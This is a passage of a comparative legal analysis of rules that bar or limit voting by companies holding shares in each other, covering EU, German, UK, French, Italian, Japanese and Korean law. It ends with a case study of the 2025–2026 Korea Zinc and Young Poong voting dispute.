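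After the first round, A and B each own exactly half of the other. Neither has a majority, so Article 67 does not stop the exchange unless one of them has a dominant influence. In the second round, A's new purchase gives it 200 of B's 300 shares, and B becomes a controlled company. B then can't lawfully subscribe for more A shares, because the law would treat A as subscribing for its own shares. B's existing 100 shares in A also lose their votes, so A's outside shareholders now elect its board.

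If B subscribed anyway, Article 59 would make the members of A's management personally liable to pay for the shares, although states may release anyone who proves they were not at fault. The remedy suits the problem well, since it brings in the money that had existed only in the accounts.

The *Second Council Directive 77/91/EEC* (1977) originally restricted purchases of a company's shares by the company itself and by anyone acting on its behalf. *Council Directive 92/101/EEC* (1992) added the rule on controlled companies. According to its preamble, the existing restrictions were meant to maintain the capital and ensure that shareholders were treated equally, and a company should not be able to avoid them by having a company it controls buy the shares. States had to bring the new rule into force by the start of 1995. To avoid disturbing its financial market, Belgium could wait until 1998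 to suspend the votes on certain existing holdings, up to 10 per cent of the votes in the parent. The rule has since moved to Article 67 with little change.

Germany had acted sixty years earlier. Cahn traces its rule to an emergency decree of 19 September 1931 and notes that the principle has not changed since. Geiger (1998) describes the decree's limits on own shares as a defence against further bankruptcies during the economic crisis. Unlike the American cases, which began with disputed elections, the German rule therefore began with failing companies and their creditors.

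Article 67 requires states to apply its rule only when the parent is a public limited company, such as a German AG or a French SA. The company that holds the shares can be public or private, and it can come from outside the European Union if its legal form is comparable to those on the directive's list. This avoids a gap in California's statute, where a wholly owned company from another state may escape the ban. The directive's list of holders includes only companies, so it leaves out trusts and foundations.

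States may make four exceptions:

- **Shares held for someone else.** The controlled company may hold its parent's shares on behalf of an outsider, much as a Delaware subsidiary may hold them as a trustee.
- **Securities dealers.** A professional dealer may hold them in the course of its business.
- **Shares bought before control began.** The company may keep them, but they lose their votes and still count in the test of the parent's net assets.
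- **Indirect control.** If the parent controls the holder only through another company, a state may suspend the votes and drop the other limits.

The exception for indirect control shows that the legislators were least willing to give up the suspension of votes. In a state that uses the exception, a parent can avoid the restrictions on buying by putting one company between itself and the buyer, but the shares still carry no vote. The 1992 preamble calls the suspension "a minimum measure" in such cases. The exceptions for dealers and for shares held on an outsider's behalf do not require it. The preamble justifies the dealer exception on the ground that the nature of the business rules out any danger to the directive's aims. That is plausible for a dealer who holds shares for a few days between customers, but less so for one who holds a large block on the day of a contested election.

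States may also replace the duty to sell or cancel the shares with a harsher rule. The votes are still suspended, but the members of the parent's management must buy the shares from the controlled company at the price it paid, unless they prove that the parent played no part in the purchase. Managers who used a subsidiary to protect their jobs would then have to pay for the shares themselves.

### Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy

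National laws differ most in what happens to the shares. The holding may be void, the controlled company may have to sell the shares, or it may keep them but be unable to vote them.

**Germany** applies nearly all its rules on own shares to controlled companies. Under section 71d of the Stock Corporation Act, a controlled or majority-owned enterprise may buy or hold its parent's shares only where the parent could. Those shares count towards the parent's general limit of 10 per cent. Under section 71b, they carry no voting, dividend or other rights while the enterprise holds them. These rules appear in juris' *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), the official English translation, and in Omnilex's *Aktiengesetz (AktG)* (1965), a German text with amendments to February 2026.

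An unlawful purchase still transfers ownership of the shares to the buyer, although the Act makes the underlying contract void, as Fest (2021) explains in *Einheit 4* for a company's own purchases. The enterprise then has a year to sell the shares. If the purchase was lawful but the total exceeds 10 per cent, it has three years to sell the excess. Any shares not sold by these deadlines must go through the procedure for cancellation. The parent can also demand the shares from the enterprise in return for their value.

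German law also clearly resolves the case that causes trouble in Delaware, in which A and B each own 60 of the other's 100 shares. Under section 19, when each of two German companies holds a majority interest in the other, both count as controlling and as controlled. A majority of the shares is enough for a majority interest, so A keeps its majority interest in B even after its 60 shares lose their votes, and the circularity in Delaware's wording does not arise. Under sections 19, 71b and 71d together, neither company has any rights from its 60 shares, and each must reduce its holding to 10 per cent or less. The sales put most of each company's shares in the hands of people who can vote them, which a voting bar alone does not do.

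In the United Kingdom, section 136 of the Companies Act 2006 bars a company from being a member, or shareholder, of its own holding company and makes any allotment or transfer of the holding company's shares to a subsidiary void. Because a void transfer leaves the shares with the seller, the subsidiary has no shares to sell and no votes to suspend. If the subsidiary lawfully acquired the shares before the ban applied to it, section 137 lets it remain a member without a vote. The Act makes exceptions for trustees, executors and securities dealers. The UK kept the rule after leaving the European Union.

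Under this approach, the outcome depends on which company buys first. Once A owns 60 per cent of B, any transfer of A shares to B is void, so B can never acquire 60 per cent of A. If B bought 60 per cent of A first, A is B's subsidiary and A's purchase of B shares fails instead. The rule also covers longer loops, because the Act treats a subsidiary's subsidiary as the parent's own. If A controls B and B controls C, C cannot acquire shares in A. An ordinary transfer therefore cannot close a loop in which every link is a majority holding, a stronger restriction than Delaware's rule imposes on any reading. Links of 50 per cent or less can still close a loop.

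In **France**, Article L233-31 of the Commercial Code bars a controlled company from voting its shares in a company that directly or indirectly controls it, and excludes those shares from the quorum. The article does not void the holding or require its sale. Other French rules can require a sale, including a limit on reciprocal holdings that applies even when neither company controls the other.

In **Italy**, Article 2359-bis of the Civil Code bars a controlled company from voting any shares it holds in its parent and limits its purchases of them. It may buy only fully paid-up shares, using only distributable profits and available reserves, and its own shareholders' meeting must approve the purchase. If the parent raises money on the capital markets, the group's total holding may not exceed a fifth of the parent's capital. A controlled company that breaches these purchase limits must sell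 the shares within a year under Article 2359-ter, and the parent must then cancel any that remain unsold.

Italy's Article 2360 also deals with the exchange between A and B more directly than the directive does. It forbids companies to create or increase capital by subscribing for each other's shares, whether or not either controls the other. It would therefore prohibit the first round, which Article 67 does not cover because each company ends with exactly half.

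### A parent with 35 per cent

These consequences follow only if one company controls the other, and the European test of control can be met without a majority of votes. Suppose A owns 35 of B's 100 shares and many small investors own the other 65. If only 40 per cent of those 65 shares are voted at a typical meeting, A casts 35 of the 61 votes, or about 57 per cent. A outvotes all the other shareholders combined as long as fewer than 35 of their 65 shares (about 54 per cent) are voted, so in practice it chooses B's board year after year.

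Suppose B owns 20 of A's 100 shares. If B may vote them, opponents of A's board need about 64 per cent of the other 80 shares to be sure of winning, instead of a bare majority. Under a pure majority test like Delaware's for corporations, B may vote, because A's 35 per cent stake in B is not a majority. Under a test of dominant influence, B may not vote if A has enough control over B's meetings.

The directive does not settle whether A's 35 per cent gives it dominant influence. Article 67 lets each state define the term, provided the definition covers two situations. In one, the parent has the right to appoint or dismiss a majority of the other company's board. In the other, the parent alone controls a majority of the votes under an agreement with other shareholders. A has no such agreement, and winning votes because other shareholders do not vote is hard to describe as a *right* to appoint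 the board. A state can therefore leave A's 35 per cent outside its rule and still comply. Both situations also require the parent to be a shareholder or member, so a state need not count influence from other sources, such as software that two firms share.

National definitions lead to different answers. Under section 17 of the German Act, the test is whether one enterprise is able to exert a controlling influence on another, whether or not it does so. In its VEBA/Gelsenberg decision of 1977, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a shareholder with less than half of the votes can have that ability if low attendance regularly gives it a majority at meetings. Italy's definition of control includes having enough votes to exercise a dominant influence at ordinary meetings, and France's includes in fact determining the decisions of the meeting. French law also presumes control above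 40 per cent if nobody else holds more, but A is below that level, so a challenger would have to prove control. The British definition covers only a majority of votes and the two situations in the directive, so A falls outside it.

| Law | Does A's 35 per cent amount to control? | If a company does control the holder, what happens to shares bought afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, if low attendance is lasting | No rights; sale of an unlawful or excess holding |
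| United Kingdom | No | The transfer is void |
| France | Yes, if A decides the meetings in fact | No vote |
| Italy | Yes, if A's votes are enough to dominate | No vote; sale if the purchase broke the limits |
| Delaware | No, if B is a corporation | No vote |

The broader definition addresses the danger of entrenchment better, because A's board picks the people who vote B's shares in A, but it is less certain to apply. Anyone can check a majority from the share register, whereas judging whether A controls B under the broader definition requires several years of attendance figures and a view on whether they will last. Attendance may also rise during a fight over A's board. If B's small shareholders come to B's next meeting and outvote A, A loses its influence over B. B's votes in A should then count again, since there is less reason to bar them once A's board no longer chooses how B casts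 them.

This makes the test more workable than it first appears, at least for companies with long and stable attendance records, but it works badly for new companies and those whose shareholders change often. France's presumption of control above 40 per cent is a sensible compromise because people can check the figure, and a challenger can still prove control below it.

### Control as a measure of lost capital

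The dominant influence test does not cover two companies that own large stakes in each other when neither controls the other. Cahn regards this as a real gap in creditor protection. When a German company controls the buyer of its shares, the 10 per cent limit also restricts how much of itself the buyer can own indirectly through its parent. No such limit applies when two companies each own just under half of the other and neither has control. Each then has an indirect interest in itself of nearly 25 per cent, the product of the two stakes.

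Cahn attributes the gap to the rules' two purposes. It makes sense to bar voting only where one company controls the other, but the loss of real assets depends only on the size of the companies' stakes in each other.

Restricting votes and protecting capital also require different ways of measuring an indirect holding. If A owns 60 per cent of M and M owns 60 per cent of B, German law attributes all of M's shares in B to A, provided A controls M. That suits a voting bar. For capital, Cahn would multiply the stakes, because if B spends 100 on A's shares, only 36 of that comes economically from A. Each of the two methods that compete under Delaware's wording is therefore correct for one of these purposes.

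Cahn would apply the capital rules by analogy to reciprocal holdings, even where neither company controls the other. Each company would have to cover its indirect interest in itself from free funds and place that amount in a reserve. After the first round between A and B, that interest is a quarter of 200, or 50, and neither company has any free funds to cover it. Cahn would limit the requirement to cases where the buyer can readily find out about the other company's stake. The buyer can do so when the stake is above 25 per cent, because German law then requires the other company to report it. The reserve would protect only creditors, and both boards could still vote their companies' shares in each other.

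## Voting limits between firms that hold stakes in each other

When two companies each own 45 per cent of the other, a pure majority test lets both boards vote those shares. Legislators in Japan, Korea, Germany, France and Italy have addressed such pairs with a threshold test that does not require control.

When two companies each own 15 per cent of the other, neither board can give the other orders as a parent's board can with a subsidiary. But each board has a reason to support the other's re-election, and can retaliate if the other stops supporting it.

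The threshold determines how much two boards can use their companies' stakes to help keep each other in office. If each company votes its stake for the other's sitting board, opponents need the same proportion of the remaining shares as they would if a company voted its own shares. That proportion is about 56 per cent when the stakes are a tenth and 67 per cent when they are a quarter.

### Japan's one-quarter rule

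Article 308(1) of Japan's Companies Act gives shareholders one vote for each share, or for each unit of shares if the company uses units. In the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Companies Act (Part I, Part II, Part III and Part IV)* (2005), the rule excludes a shareholder over which the company may have "substantial control" through holding a quarter or more of that shareholder's votes or for "other reasons". Under the Act, the Ministry of Justice specifies which shareholders these are.

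The ministry did so in Article 67 of an ordinance, which appears in English in Japanese Law Translation's *Regulations for Enforcement of the Companies Act* (2006). If A and its subsidiaries hold a quarter or more of the votes in B, B cannot vote its shares in A. The ordinance uses only this voting test. The words "or other reasons" seem to let the ministry add other forms of influence without new legislation.

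Suppose A owns 25 of B's 100 shares and B owns 10 of A's 100. B loses its 10 votes in A, while A keeps its 25 votes in B because B's stake in A is below a quarter. A's other shareholders can then elect its board with 46 of their 90 shares, and that board casts a quarter of the votes in B. *相互保有株式の議決権制限に係る省令改正* (堀内, 2006), a Daiwa Institute of Research note, illustrates the rule with a similar one-way case. The rule bars B from voting because A's stake might let A's board influence how B votes.

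If companies A and B each own 30 of the other's 100 shares, neither can vote those shares, and the other shareholders elect both boards. If A's stake in B falls to 24, B regains its 30 votes in A, but A still cannot vote in B because B owns 30 of A's shares. Two companies can therefore vote in each other only if each owns less than a quarter of the other.

### How the ordinance counts votes

Japan's rule would have the same circularity as Delaware's if barred votes were left out of the count. If A and B each held 30 of the other's 100 votes, A would have none of the 70 votes left in B, so B could vote its shares in A again.

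The Japanese text of Article 67 makes clear in a parenthesis that the count includes votes a shareholder cannot exercise because of Article 308(1) itself or a similar rule in another law, including a foreign one. A therefore still holds 30 of 100 votes in B, and B still holds 30 of 100 in A. The English translation is confusing and can be read as leaving out the votes that cannot be exercised. Japanese Law Translation publishes both texts. A Delaware court would have to settle the same question by interpretation.

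A company's own shares are treated differently. The company has no votes on them under Article 308(2), and Article 67 does not add them back to the total. If B holds 20 of its own 100 shares, A apparently reaches the threshold with 20 shares, a quarter of the other 80. B can therefore lose its votes in A by buying back its own shares, even if A buys none.

The count also excludes shares that carry no vote on any proposal to elect officers (other than the outside auditor) or amend the company's articles. A could supply most of B's capital through such shares without affecting B's votes in A. This exclusion fits a rule based on A's influence over B, but it allows the kind of structure in *Speiser v. Baker*, where Health-Chem held nearly all the equity in its shareholder but few of the votes.

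The ordinance adds the holdings of A's subsidiaries to A's own. If A holds 15 per cent of B and A's subsidiary holds another 10 per cent, B cannot vote its shares in A. A subsidiary here is any business whose financial and business policies A controls. A ordinarily has control if it holds more than half of the votes, or if it holds 40 per cent or more and there is other evidence of control, such as a board majority made up of A's current or former staff, or more than half of the business's borrowed funds coming from A.

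The ordinance does not do the same on B's side. Suppose A owns 30 per cent of B, and B's subsidiary T owns shares in A. T is the shareholder, and A holds no votes in T, directly or through a subsidiary of its own. On the wording, T can vote its shares in A, although B's board controls T. B could therefore avoid the bar by moving its shares in A into a subsidiary.

Under Article 67, A must be a Japanese stock company, the ordinary form with shares and a shareholders' meeting, but the shareholder, B, can be any company, partnership or equivalent business, Japanese or foreign.

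The one exception is that B may vote if nobody else can vote on the proposal. Suppose a wholly owned subsidiary acquires a quarter of its parent's votes through a merger. Without the exception, the parent could not vote at the subsidiary's meeting, so nobody could elect the subsidiary's board.

The exception has a less welcome effect when companies A and B own all of each other's shares. B is then the only possible voter at A's meeting, so B may vote, and A may vote at B's meeting for the same reason. The ordinance avoids a meeting with no eligible voters, but it does so by returning the votes to the two boards. The outcome is less clear if two barred companies together own all of A's shares, because each could argue that the other has no vote.

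### Stakes that change before the meeting

Japanese companies usually set a *record date*, which fixes who may vote at a meeting up to three months later. For Article 67, A's stake in B could be measured on that date or at the meeting. 堀内 reports that the law did not make clear which applied until the ministry amended the ordinance in April 2006, shortly before the new Companies Act took effect on 1 May.

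The ordinance uses the figures on the record date, or on the meeting date if the company has not set a record date, and then adjusts for later changes. If A learns of a change that affects B's right to vote, and A has not yet settled the details of the meeting, the new figures apply from the day A learned of it. A "may" take changes after that into account, up to the day of the meeting.

Suppose A's record date is 31 March, its board settles the details of the meeting on 15 May, and the meeting is on 25 June. If A buys a quarter of B in April, B cannot vote its shares in A. If A buys the stake on 10 June, the ordinance lets A choose whether to count it. The choice is practical, because a company that has already sent out voting forms should not have to redo them whenever somebody trades. But A's directors may be choosing whether a hostile shareholder can vote on their jobs. The ordinance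 sets no condition on the choice, so a shareholder who wanted to challenge it would need a more general argument, such as that the directors abused their powers.

### The separate ban on buying a parent's shares

Article 135 of the Companies Act, also in the translation by Japanese Law Translation, forbids a subsidiary to acquire its parent's shares. The exceptions include shares acquired through a merger, a company split or the purchase of another company's whole business, but the subsidiary must dispose of such shares "at an appropriate time".

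橋元 (1982), in *子会社による親会社の株式取得*, described the law when the ban on subsidiaries acquiring their parent's shares was new. Before the ban, most scholars treated a purchase by a wholly owned subsidiary as a purchase by the parent, but they disagreed about subsidiaries that were 80 or 90 per cent owned. The reform applied the ban to subsidiaries in which the parent held a majority of the shares. The present Act defines a subsidiary more broadly, by control over its policies. 堀内 noted that this definition could also extend the voting limit, which adds subsidiaries' holdings to the company's own.

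If A owns 30 per cent of B without controlling it, B may buy and keep A shares but not vote them. If A controls B, B must not buy them at all, and the voting ban nearly always applies too. The exception arises because A can control B under the ordinance while holding less than a quarter of B's votes itself, if close allies hold enough of the rest and, for instance, A's people make up a majority of B's board. Article 135 then bars B from buying more A shares, but the one-quarter test for the voting ban does not count the allies' votes, so B can apparently still vote any A shares it already has.

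Japan began another review of the Companies Act in 2025. It focuses on share issues and shareholders' meetings, including a way for companies to identify the investors behind nominee shareholders. The one-quarter rule is not among its main subjects, though better information about who owns shares would make it easier to apply.

### Korea's one-tenth rule

Article 369(3) of Korea's Commercial Act sets a much lower threshold. If A owns more than a tenth of B's issued shares, B's shares in A carry no vote. Shares in B held by A's subsidiaries count toward that tenth, even if A itself owns none. If S, a subsidiary of A, owns more than a tenth of B, B cannot vote its shares in S or in A.

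If two companies each hold 12 per cent of the other, neither can vote those shares in Korea, but both can in Japan. Korea's rule avoids the circularity in Delaware's wording because it counts issued shares whether or not they can vote.

Counting shares has its own drawback, because it measures influence less well than Japan's method. Suppose B has 100 voting and 100 nonvoting shares. If A owns 30 of the nonvoting shares, it has 15 per cent of the total, and the rule, read literally, bars B from voting in A, even though A has no votes in B. If A instead owns 20 of the voting shares, it has exactly a tenth of the total, and B can still vote in A, even though A has a fifth of the votes in B.

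Korea's Supreme Court (대법원) measures A's stake in B on the day of A's meeting, following its own 2009 decision, but identifies B's shares in A by the record date. Suppose B owns 20 of A's 100 shares on the record date and A owns nothing in B. If A buys 11 per cent of B the day before the meeting, B loses all 20 votes. Even if B had sold its 20 shares after the record date, they would carry no vote, because the buyer was not on the register in time and only B could have voted them.

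This approach fits the rule's purpose, since A's influence over B matters when B votes. It also lets A's management bar B from voting after seeing who its opponents are. Japan's adjustments allow something similar, but Korea's rule leaves A no choice, because a stake above a tenth on the meeting day always counts.

The Supreme Court of Korea (대법원) has also held that a foreign subsidiary's stake can count toward the voting limit. The limit applies to voting at a Korean company's meeting, which a foreign subsidiary's stake could distort as much as a Korean one's. But the Act defines a subsidiary by its issued shares, so the court reasoned that a subsidiary must be a stock company. A stake held by a foreign business of another form may therefore not count.

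Article 342-3 requires a company that acquires more than a tenth of another company's shares to notify that company without delay. The Supreme Court explained in 2001 that this lets the target respond by buying more than a tenth of the acquirer's shares, which removes the acquirer's votes in the target. The Korean legislation thus serves partly as a takeover defence, an odd use for a rule that elsewhere protects shareholders from their own directors.

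### Germany's cap and the advantage of first notice

The German limit applies only if each company owns more than a quarter of the other's shares, which makes them reciprocally interlinked under section 19 of the Stock Corporation Act. Both must be capital companies, such as an AG or a GmbH (the private limited company), with their seats in Germany. Shares held by enterprises that a company controls count toward its stake. If one company controls the other, the stricter rules on controlled companies apply instead.

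Section 328 then limits the rights each company can exercise if at least one of the two is an AG or a KGaA (a partnership limited by shares). Once a company knows of the reciprocal holding, or receives the other's notice of a stake above a quarter, it can exercise rights from at most a quarter of the other's shares. The limit covers nearly all rights, including dividends and votes.

Sections 20 and 21 require a company to give notice of a stake above a quarter, and it has no rights from its shares until it does. A company escapes the cap if it gives this notice before receiving one from the other company and before learning of the reciprocal holding. Suppose A and B are unlisted, each owns 40 of the other's 100 shares, and each supports the other's board. If B gave notice first, B may vote all 40 of its shares in A, but A may vote only 25 of its shares in B. Opponents of A's board then need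 51 of the other 60 shares. Opponents of B's board need 43 of the other 60, because only 85 shares can vote. In Japan, neither company could vote its 40 shares, so opponents of either board would need 31 of the other 60.

Favoring the company that gives notice first makes some sense, because that company bought its stake before there was any circularity to avoid. This is fair between the two companies, but it does little for A's outside shareholders, who face 40 votes cast by B's board no matter how promptly B gave notice.

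For listed companies, the legislature added a more useful rule in 1998. A company that knows of the reciprocal holding cannot vote in elections to the other's supervisory board, the body that appoints and dismisses the managers. As worded, the rule applies even to a company that gave notice first. If A and B are listed, 31 of the 60 other shares are enough to elect the shareholders' candidates to either supervisory board. Each company may still vote up to a quarter of the other's shares on a merger or a change to the articles, which gives its investment some protection.

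The German rule has two gaps. Two companies with stakes of 60 and 20 per cent in each other fall outside section 19's two-way test, although the rules on control will apply to them. Companies with stakes of 35 and 24 per cent may fall outside both. The reciprocal limit also does not apply to a foreign company, even if it and a German company each own 40 per cent of the other.

### Forced sales in France and Italy

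Article L233-29 of the French Commercial Code limits ownership as well as votes. A company limited by shares may not own shares in another company that holds more than 10 per cent of its capital. If A owns 11 per cent of B, B may not own any A shares. Unless the companies agree on another way to comply, the one with the smaller stake must sell it. If the stakes are equal, each must reduce its own to 10 per cent. A company cannot vote the shares it has to sell. Article L233-30 sets similar limits where one of the two companies has another legal form.

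The French rule protects capital better than a voting bar because it breaks up the reciprocal holding. Requiring the smaller stake to be sold is also simple, but it can favour the company with more money. If A has 11 per cent of B and B has 9 per cent of A, A can keep its stake and wait for B to sell.

Italy's rule for listed companies is in Article 121 of its consolidated finance law of 1998. It applies when each company's stake in the other exceeds the threshold at which investors must disclose their holdings. After a 2016 amendment, this threshold was 3 per cent, or 5 per cent for small and medium-sized companies. The company that crossed the threshold second cannot vote the excess and must sell it within twelve months. If it does not sell in time, it loses the votes on its whole stake. If nobody can establish which company crossed second, the rule applies to both unless they agree otherwise.

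To prevent evasion, Article 121 also provides that if a shareholder owns more than the limit in a listed company, that company and whoever controls it may not exceed the limit in another listed company that the shareholder controls. They lose the votes on any excess. The Article exempts stakes acquired through a public offer for at least 60 per cent of the ordinary shares, where the buyer is seeking control and not just exchanging support.

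The table describes how each rule applies to B's voting as a shareholder at A's meeting, unless an entry refers to both companies.

| Country | Trigger | Whose votes are lost | Do indirect holdings count? | Entities covered | Date of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A holds 25% or more of B's votes | All of B's | Yes, those of A's subsidiaries | A: Japanese stock company. B: company, partnership or equivalent, including foreign | Record date, adjusted for later changes; otherwise meeting date |
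| Korea | A holds more than 10% of B's issued shares | All of B's | Yes, those of A's subsidiaries, including foreign ones | Stock companies | Meeting date for A's stake; record date for B's shares |
| Germany | Each holds more than 25% of the other | Those above 25%, unless the holder gave notice first; all in supervisory board elections at listed companies | Yes, those of controlled enterprises | German capital companies, at least one an AG or KGaA | When the holder learns of the reciprocal holding or receives notice |
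| France | One holds more than 10% of the other's capital | Those on shares that a company must sell, usually the smaller stake | The article does not mention them | Companies limited by shares; a companion article covers other forms | No set date; the limit applies continuously |
| Italy | Each holds more than the disclosure level, 3% after 2016 for most companies | The excess of whichever crossed second; all if it does not sell in time | Yes, under the disclosure rules | Listed companies | The day each crossed the limit |

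Suppose A owns 30 per cent of B, B owns 12 per cent of A, and neither controls the other. In Japan, only B loses its votes. In Korea, both companies lose their votes. In Germany, both keep them because B's stake is too small. In France, B must sell its stake unless the companies agree on another solution. In Italy, if both are listed, the outcome depends on which of them passed the limit second. Only Japanese and Korean law makes a shareholder's right to vote at a company's meeting depend on whether that company has a stake in the shareholder.

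### Why the fractions differ

The share of outside votes that opponents need rises smoothly with the size of the stakes, from about 52 per cent when the stakes are 3 per cent to two thirds when they are 25 per cent. Because nothing changes abruptly at a tenth or a quarter, legislators had to choose the limit on other grounds.

Germany's figure matches the blocking minority in its company law. Changing an AG's articles ordinarily takes three quarters of the capital represented at the meeting, so a holder of more than a quarter can always block it. Italy uses its disclosure threshold, which is practical because each company should already know about the other's stake. Japan's quarter is lower than its blocking minority, since major decisions there need two thirds of the votes cast. The Act's phrase "substantial control" suggests that the figure is a rough proxy for influence.

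A threshold of 25 per cent is a reasonable proxy for influence. If A owns 25 of B's 100 shares and half of the other 75 are voted, A casts 40 per cent of the votes at B's meeting. If A owns 10 shares and half of the other 90 are voted, it casts about 18 per cent. A 10 per cent stake will rarely let A's board decide who runs B. The Korean and French thresholds make more sense as limits on exchanges of favours, which two boards can arrange without either having much influence over the other.

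No threshold is clearly low enough to stop companies exchanging favours through their votes, and each rule applies mainly to two companies at a time. Several allied companies can each stay below even a low threshold and together hold a large block. With a lower threshold, such a group needs more members but can still form.

### What a low threshold costs ordinary alliances

Companies often buy stakes in each other for reasons unrelated to protecting their boards. Suppose a carmaker buys 12 per cent of a battery supplier to help pay for a factory, and the supplier takes 2 per cent of the carmaker in return. Under the Korean rule, the supplier cannot vote its 2 per cent, even on a merger that would end the alliance. Under the French rule, it ordinarily has to sell the stake. Neither result helps the carmaker's other shareholders much, because 2 per cent would rarely decide an election.

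The partners can adapt by keeping the larger stake at 10 per cent or by using a contract instead of shares. They lose little if the shares were mainly a gesture, but more if the supplier needs the capital or each side wants a vote to protect a long-term investment.

A low threshold also makes it cheap for directors to remove an opposing shareholder's votes. Suppose A is worth 1,000 and B is worth 400, and B owns 20 per cent of A. A's directors can remove B's votes by having A buy a large enough stake in B. At B's current value, this would take just over 40 of A's money in Korea and 100 in Japan. The purchase removes a fifth of the votes in A, possibly those most likely to be cast against the directors. Korea Zinc's management relied on the one-tenth rule in this way against the company's largest shareholder. A rule meant to stop directors from using company money to stay in office can therefore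 help them do so.

Italy and Germany reduce these drawbacks. In Italy, the two companies can agree to raise the limit, from 3 to 5 per cent for most companies since the 2016 amendment, if the ordinary shareholders' meetings of both approve the agreement in advance. This allows a genuine alliance if the shareholders whose votes it would dilute consent, though each company would do better to exclude its partner from that vote. Germany's rule for listed companies bars the holder from voting in supervisory board elections but lets it vote up to a quarter of the shares on other matters. This addresses the worry about entrenchment more precisely than a ban on all voting, and a legislature that wanted a threshold as low as Korea's could combine it with a bar limited to board elections. The law would still need to disregard stakes that a company bought after a fight over its own board had begun.

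## Korea Zinc: a voting limit used by management against its largest shareholder

In early 2025, the managers of Korea Zinc, the world's largest zinc smelting company, used Korea's one-tenth rule to stop its largest shareholder, the listed company Young Poong, from electing a new board. Young Poong owned 25.4 per cent of Korea Zinc. Its ally, the private equity firm MBK Partners, held another 15.57 per cent, according to KED Global's *MBK's fight for Korea Zinc control drags on after court ruling*. Korea Zinc's chairman, Choi Yun-beom, and his allies held about 34 per cent, according to The Korea Times's *Korea Zinc chairman defends management rights after fierce battle with MBK*. Without Young Poong's votes, the alliance's share would fall from about 41 per cent to less than 16 per cent.

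### A purchase on the eve of a meeting

The day before Korea Zinc's extraordinary shareholders' meeting on 23 January 2025, Sun Metals Corporation (SMC) bought 10.33 per cent of Young Poong. SMC is a subsidiary of Sun Metals Holdings (SMH), which is a subsidiary of Korea Zinc. Both SMC and SMH are Australian. According to Young Poong, SMC paid parties connected with Choi 57.5 billion won for the shares (전준강, 2026, *영풍 의결권 막은 고려아연 해외 출자, 공정위 심판대로*).

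The purchase completed an ownership loop from Korea Zinc through the two Australian companies to Young Poong and back to Korea Zinc. Because a subsidiary now held more than a tenth of Young Poong, Korea Zinc declared that Young Poong could not vote its shares in Korea Zinc under Article 369(3) of the Commercial Act.

The meeting then capped the number of directors and elected seven of management's nominees, a figure from the alliance's own release, *Court Rules Voting Rights Restriction on Young Poong as Unlawful* (PR Newswire, 2025). The cap mattered as much as the seats because Korea Zinc had until then had no limit on board size, and the alliance had planned to win control by electing enough new directors to outnumber the existing ones.

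### Why SMC did not count and SMH did

On 7 March 2025, the Seoul Central District Court suspended all of the January resolutions except the introduction of cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "Yeongpung Voting Rights Restriction Unfair"* (2025), the judges read Article 369(3) as applying only when every company involved is a stock company, the ordinary Korean form. SMC is a "Pty Ltd", an Australian form for closely held companies, which the judges thought was closer to a Korean limited company.

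Judges in a later damages case said SMC stands apart because it restricts transfers of its shares, limits the number of its shareholders and faces restrictions on listing, according to 양길모 (2026), in *법원 "고려아연, 영풍 의결권 제한은 불법"*.

Company form seldom matters between Korean companies, since about 89.5 per cent of them were stock companies in March 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). It matters when a group uses a foreign subsidiary, because a court then has to decide which Korean company form the subsidiary most resembles. But the form has little to do with entrenchment, because a tenth of Young Poong's shares gives Korea Zinc the same influence whichever of its subsidiaries holds them.

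The requirement was also easy to avoid. The court had not decided whether a foreign company could ever qualify, and The Asia Business Daily pointed out at the time that Choi could move the stake to SMH. SMC soon transferred the shares to SMH as a dividend in kind, which is paid in assets instead of cash.

### A contest over dates

Young Poong meanwhile transferred its Korea Zinc shares to a subsidiary to which the bar would not apply (Kim, Ku and Kim 2025, *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*). The alliance also asked the court to let Young Poong vote at Korea Zinc's annual meeting on 28 March.

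The court refused on 27 March, as the same newspaper reported in *Court Rules in Favor of Korea Zinc* (2025). Young Poong itself had held the shares on 31 December 2024, the record date for the annual meeting, so the later transfer did not help it. SMH's stake counted even though SMH had received it only in March, because Korean courts measure a company's stake in its shareholder on the day of the meeting.

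Young Poong tried again that evening, when its annual meeting approved a dividend of 0.04 new shares for each existing share. This cut SMH's stake to 9.96 per cent. The dilution makes sense only if SMH received none of the new shares, presumably because it had become a shareholder too late to qualify. The next morning, SMH raised its stake to 10.03 per cent by buying 1,350 more Young Poong shares, which would have cost about 400 million won at the price SMC had paid in January. Korea Zinc's meeting, due to start at 9 a.m., opened at about 11:30, and the chair announced that Young Poong could not vote.

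The two dates heavily favoured management. Korea Zinc could restore its stake on the morning of the meeting, but Young Poong would have had to move its shares by the end of December, three weeks before SMC bought anything.

The meeting elected five of management's candidates and three of the alliance's 17. It also approved a cap of 19 directors, with 71.11 per cent of the shares present in favour. Korean law requires two thirds of the votes present for such a change to a company's articles. If Young Poong had voted against the cap, support would have been about 53 per cent with every other share present, and less with lower attendance, so the bar on its voting decided the result.

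### What the injunction cases decided

Young Poong argued more broadly that Korea Zinc had abused the rule even if it met every condition. The Seoul High Court rejected this argument in June 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Dismisses Injunction to Suspend Korea Zinc AGM Resolutions* (2025). The judges found it "difficult to conclude" that Korea Zinc had abused its defensive rights or acted in bad faith. They described Korea's rules on reciprocal holdings as a way to prevent mutual control and make management more stable. The stability purpose favors a board in this position, because disabling an opponent's votes nearly always makes management more stable.

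The Supreme Court let that decision stand on 2 April 2026. Korea Zinc's own release, *Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Korea Zinc's Voting Restriction* (PR Newswire, 2026), quotes the court's main points, which are that a foreign company can be a subsidiary under Article 369(3), that SMH was functionally equivalent to a Korean stock company, and that the High Court had made no legal error about abuse of rights.

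On 28 August 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the finding that the January bar was unlawful. It saw no error in the conclusion that SMC was neither the same as a Korean stock company nor most similar to one, according to *Supreme Court rules Korea Zinc's SMC-based restriction of Young Poong's voting rights 'unlawful'* (Lee, 2026). The two outcomes are consistent because they depend on the difference between SMC and SMH. Korea Zinc could therefore play down its defeat, telling Hur (2026), in *Supreme Court Rules "KoreaZinc's Restriction on Youngpoong's Voting Rights Was Unlawful"*, that its present management and governance rested on the March meeting, which the August decision did not affect.

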